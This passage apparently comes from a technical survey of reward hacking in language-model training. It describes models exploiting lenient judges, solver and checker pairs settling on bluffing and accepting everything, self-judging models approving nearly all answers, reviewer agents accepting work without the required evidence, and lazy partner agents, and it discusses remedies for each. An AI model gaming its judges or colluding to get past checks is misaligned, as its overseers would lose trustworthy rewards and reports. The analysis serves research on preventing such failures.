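With 256 responses per step, a phrase that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A phrase that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time earns about two, so the model should exploit the more common phrase first.

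Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks by fine-tuning because their 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely produced them on its own. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12 main runs where the model went on to exploit the judge, while the trick the judge accepted most often did so in only six. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded response in its group and so gets a large advantage.

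Training can change how often the model uses a trick, but it can change how often a given trick passes only if the judge is learning too.

### Paid to agree

Suppose a solver submits answers and a checker accepts or rejects them. The trainer gives each of them a reward of 10 whenever the checker accepts, assuming that agreement is a sign of good work. A solver that works on the problem is right 80% of the time, and a checker that checks the answers accepts all the correct ones and no others. Working reduces the solver's reward by 1, perhaps through a penalty on long outputs. The solver's average reward is listed first.

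| | Checker checks | Checker accepts everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Solver works** | 7, 8 | 9, 10 |
| **Solver bluffs** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The designer wants the 7, 8 outcome, but the checker earns more by accepting everything, whatever the solver does. The solver then does better by bluffing, so the only equilibrium is a bluffing solver with a checker that accepts everything.

Bluffing and leniency also make each other more attractive. Bluffing lowers the solver's reward by 7 if the checker is careful but raises it by 1 if the checker is lenient. Leniency raises the checker's reward by 2 if the solver works and by 10 if it bluffs. If the trainer froze a careful checker and trained only the solver, the solver would learn to work.

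More reliable training wouldn't help here. This is a potential game whose potential is the shared payment minus the solver's cost, so small gradient steps lead to the bad equilibrium. A search for profitable deviations would find none, and both agents earn more there than at the intended outcome.

Rewarding the checker for correct verdicts fixes this. If its reward is 10 when its verdict matches a test of the answer and 0 otherwise, it always gets 10 by checking. By accepting everything, it gets 8 if the solver works on the problem and 0 if the solver bluffs. The checker therefore checks, and the solver does better by working.

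*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a real case of the lenient checker. One model both wrote responses and judged whether they met a list of requirements, and its verdicts supplied the reward. The training objective therefore rewarded better responses and more generous judging alike. The model learned to answer "Yes" to almost every requirement. Over 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by roughly 19 points, to well below where it had started.

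### An empty answer is easy to grade

Checking verdicts against the truth doesn't remove every flaw. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. As a generator, it earned 1 if its program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. As a verifier, it gave each program in a pair a score v between 0 and 1, and earned

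½ × Σ (1 − |v − y|), counting only programs with |v − y| ≤ 0.2,

where y is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

The 0.2 cut-off, which gives a score of 0.5 no reward, prevents what Singh and colleagues call the safe bet collapse. Without the cut-off, the verifier learned to give every program a middling score such as 0.5, which is never badly wrong but doesn't show which program is better. If a program is correct with probability p, a score of 1 earns p on average and a score of 0 earns 1 − p, so one of them always does at least as well as 0.5. But when p is 1/2, every score earns the same on average, so a verifier that can't yet tell programs apart gains nothing by moving away from 0.5.

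A verifier could make the safe bet even if the programs came from a fixed collection, but the other collapse, the empty solution loop, involves both roles. An empty program is obviously wrong, so the verifier can score it near 0 and get almost the full reward. If training includes pairs in which both programs are wrong, the generator may gradually produce more empty or trivially wrong programs, which are easy for the verifier to score.

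This doesn't increase the generator's own reward, since an empty program fails the tests. The drift probably occurs because the two roles share weights. When all attempts at a problem fail, GRPO gives the generator no signal, but the verifier's reward for judging those failures still changes the shared weights. Singh and colleagues don't measure either collapse, so this explanation is untested.

Their remedy is to train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. A generator that wrote only empty programs would then leave the verifier with no pairs to train on and therefore no reward. The rule also makes it safer for the verifier to be lenient, because a verifier that gave every program full marks would earn at least half the maximum reward on every pair. It would still earn less than an accurate verifier whenever one program was wrong.

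With both changes, the model's first-attempt success rate on three coding benchmarks was 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs.

Models that write tests for code can exploit a similar flaw. If the reward depends on how many tests the code passes, the easiest way to raise it is to write tests that any code would pass. Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, calls this permissiveness collapse. Nunez instead rewards a test for how much its results reveal about whether programs are correct, as measured against trusted tests. A test that every program passes therefore gets no reward.

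*Code-A1* (2026) describes another precaution for a setup in which one model writes both code and tests. The trainer hides the code while the model writes the tests, so the model can't tailor easy tests to its own program. But this also prevents it from aiming tests at the program's particular weaknesses. The main method in *Code-A1* avoids this trade-off by training separate models as opponents.

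### When the opponent doesn't help

Training the models as opponents removes the incentive to agree, but it doesn't protect against a flawed judge. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one 3-billion-parameter model plays both a challenger, which writes instructions, and a solver, which responds to them. A fixed reward model scores the responses. The solver earns the score, and the challenger earns the negative of the solver's average score.

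In some runs, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even when code clearly didn't help, because the reward model gave such answers high scores. The challenger had an incentive to find instructions on which this failed. But if a reward model overrates Python on every kind of instruction, no such instructions exist, and the challenger can't expose the flaw.

The challenger's reward is also flawed, because a meaningless instruction can lower the solver's score as effectively as a difficult one. Paulus and colleagues had a similar concern about gibberish in safety training. Kuba and colleagues use a KL penalty to keep the challenger's instructions close to ordinary language, but the penalty alone didn't prevent the games from degenerating.

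They therefore added a quality score to both players' rewards. The original model, kept frozen, rates each exchange from 0 to 7 on criteria such as whether the instruction is clear and the response useful. Suppose a garbled instruction leads to an average reward-model score of 0 and a quality score of 1, while a difficult but clear one leads to scores of 1 and 6. Without the quality score, the challenger earns 0 for the garbled instruction and −1 for the clear one. With it, the challenger earns 1 and 5, so training now favors the clear instruction.

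The two players' rewards no longer sum to zero, so the guarantees for zero-sum games no longer apply. But Kuba and colleagues report that, with this change, training could continue more or less indefinitely.

The effect on benchmark results was smaller. The table shows how often each model beat the original on an instruction-following test. Ties count separately, so a model no better than the original would win about a third of the time.

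| Starting model | Before self-play | Self-play without quality score | Self-play with quality score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | about 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Model already trained on human-chosen instructions | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

These runs used a more reliable reward model than the one that overrated Python, so they don't show how well the quality score prevents that trick. The quality score also comes from a fixed judge, which could have its own flaws.

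### Reviewers that stop asking for evidence

Accurate feedback can also teach agents to break a rule. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, study two agents that work together for ten episodes in a game devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In each episode, both agents solve a task and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete work log. In the restricted version, the logs run to thousands of characters but the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rule always requires them to reject. Each agent earns 10 points for each verdict, its own or its partner's, that judged the work correctly.

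Suppose the partner's work is correct with probability p. Without the log, accepting earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above 1/2. The agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earns about 8.7 on average and rejecting about 1.3. The better the agents get at their tasks, the more reward they lose by following the rule.

A penalty for accepting bad work is hard to set correctly. Let a correct verdict earn 1, a wrong rejection −1 and a wrong acceptance −(1 + λ). Rejecting without the log then pays more only if

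λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty λ must exceed about 11 when p is 0.87, 36 when p is 0.95 and 196 when p is 0.99, so a designer would have to keep raising λ as the agents improved.

Luo and colleagues instead base the training reward on evidence. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, even if the work is correct. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. Rejecting is now the best choice when the log is missing, whatever the value of p. Obtaining the log and judging correctly earns more.

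Qwen3.6-27B was trained with this reward on 192 interactions of six episodes each. In ten-episode tests on new tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents' success rate on their own tasks hardly changed, moving from 87.0% to 86.5%. In the version of the game where the log could be sent, the model accepted work after receiving the log about as often as it had before training.

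Even with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both agents were untrained. The improvement is therefore not just a convention between trained partners.

The original leniency came from notes the agents wrote to themselves after each of the ten episodes, not from joint fine-tuning, since their weights never changed. After learning that its rejections were wrong, an agent often wrote a note relaxing the rule. Luo and colleagues argue that training on the same feedback would reinforce this behaviour, but they don't test this. Their experiments show that the feedback encourages leniency and that a different training reward can remove it.

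An agent that guesses whether the work is correct is also more likely to be right if it accepts. Under the game's scoring, two agents that always accept average 17.4 points out of 20, compared with 2.6 for two that always reject. The designer wanted agents to base their verdicts on evidence, but the scoring didn't reward that.

### A partner that stops contributing

A team can also learn unwanted behavior when the reward is exactly what the designer wanted. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined ReMA, in which a planner and a reasoner take turns working on a mathematics problem. The two agents share one set of weights, and their reward depends on the final answer. After training, the reasoner often left its turns blank or copied the planner.

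For example, one problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 2,520. The reasoner wrote no working and gave 2,520 as the final answer. A reasoner that did its own work might have found the correct answer, 1,260.

Zhang and colleagues trace this laziness to the loss. To keep long conversations from dominating the updates, ReMA's version of GRPO divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns, T. A single turn then contributes g = Z/T to the gradient, where Z is what it would contribute without the division. For a short and a long conversation that begin the same way and earn the same reward, their theorem says

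|g_short| / |g_long| = (T_long / T_short) / κ, where κ = |Z_long| / |Z_short|.

Suppose a two-turn conversation and a four-turn conversation both succeed with an advantage of +1. If κ is 1, a turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/4 in the long one, so training reinforces the short conversation's turn twice as strongly. The two updates are equal only if κ is 2. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied turns were consistently shorter than the others.

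Among failed conversations, dividing by T favours the longer ones. With an advantage of −1, the weights are −1/2 for the short conversation and −1/4 for the long one, so training discourages the short one more. Zhang and colleagues write that it penalises the shorter one less, which contradicts their own theorem. If short and long conversations succeeded equally often, this effect would roughly cancel the bias towards short successes, so the theorem can explain only part of the laziness.

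The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500.

| Version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, prompted to avoid trivial responses | 75.6% |
| Trained with Dr. MAMR, the full remedy | 78.4% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems, so ReMA's training neither improved results on this test nor clearly harmed them.

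Zhang and colleagues report that removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it. Dr. MAMR therefore also rewards turns that influence the next one, and lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. Putting the division back into the full method lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 55.0% on problems from AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, and from 52.3% to 47.9% on OlympiadBench. Removing the reward for influence instead lowered accuracy slightly more, to 52.5% and 45.3%. No run removed only the division, so these results don't show how much that change achieves by itself.

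Simply adding a reward for each turn didn't fix the problem. When Zhang and colleagues scored every turn with a separate reward model, training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking.

A single model can face a similar bias if the trainer divides the loss by the number of tokens, which favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. With two agents, one agent can shorten the exchange by doing nothing. In Dr. MAS, the search team stopped calling its search agent, again because of the loss rather than the reward.

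### Should the judge learn too?

A model trained against a fixed judge has time to find the judge's flaws. Updating the judge during training may correct those flaws or make the judge more lenient. *Cooper* (2025) reports evidence in favor of updating. With a fixed reward model as the judge, training rewards jumped to nearly the maximum around step 120, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52%. When the trainer updated the reward model during the run, rewards stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

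Singh and colleagues also found that their verifier did better when trained on the generator's current programs than when trained on programs collected beforehand from the original model. Training on current programs exposes the verifier to the kinds of mistakes it has to judge.

Retraining a judge on known tricks has had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 answers to a judge's training data, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled wrong. Judges trained on this data accepted almost none of the empty openers, including ones they hadn't seen in training. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on tricks found during training didn't stop reward hacking in counselling and creative writing. Adding specific penalties and updating them as new tricks appeared worked better.

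The strongest evidence against training the judge comes from *Soft-SVeRL*, where the verifier learned to approve almost everything. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model and its judge can also converge on a form of hacking that is harder to detect.

Differences in what the judge learns from explain much of the disagreement. In *V1*, test results determine the judge's reward, so it can't increase its reward by approving bad programs. In *Soft-SVeRL*, the judge's own approval is the reward. Training the judge is therefore much safer when its verdicts are checked against something outside the models.

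Checking only one agent against correct answers may not prevent performance from collapsing. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies self-play between a proposer, which writes coding problems, and a solver. Without a filter on which problems entered training, performance collapsed irreversibly under every reward design tested. Giving the proposer access to correct answers sped up the collapse when the solver's reward didn't depend on those answers.

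Adding more models as judges is a weak substitute for an outside check, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites evidence that wrong answers that fool one language model judge tend to fool judges from other model families. It also cites a finding that tests written after the code caught 14% of its faults, while tests written independently caught 25%.
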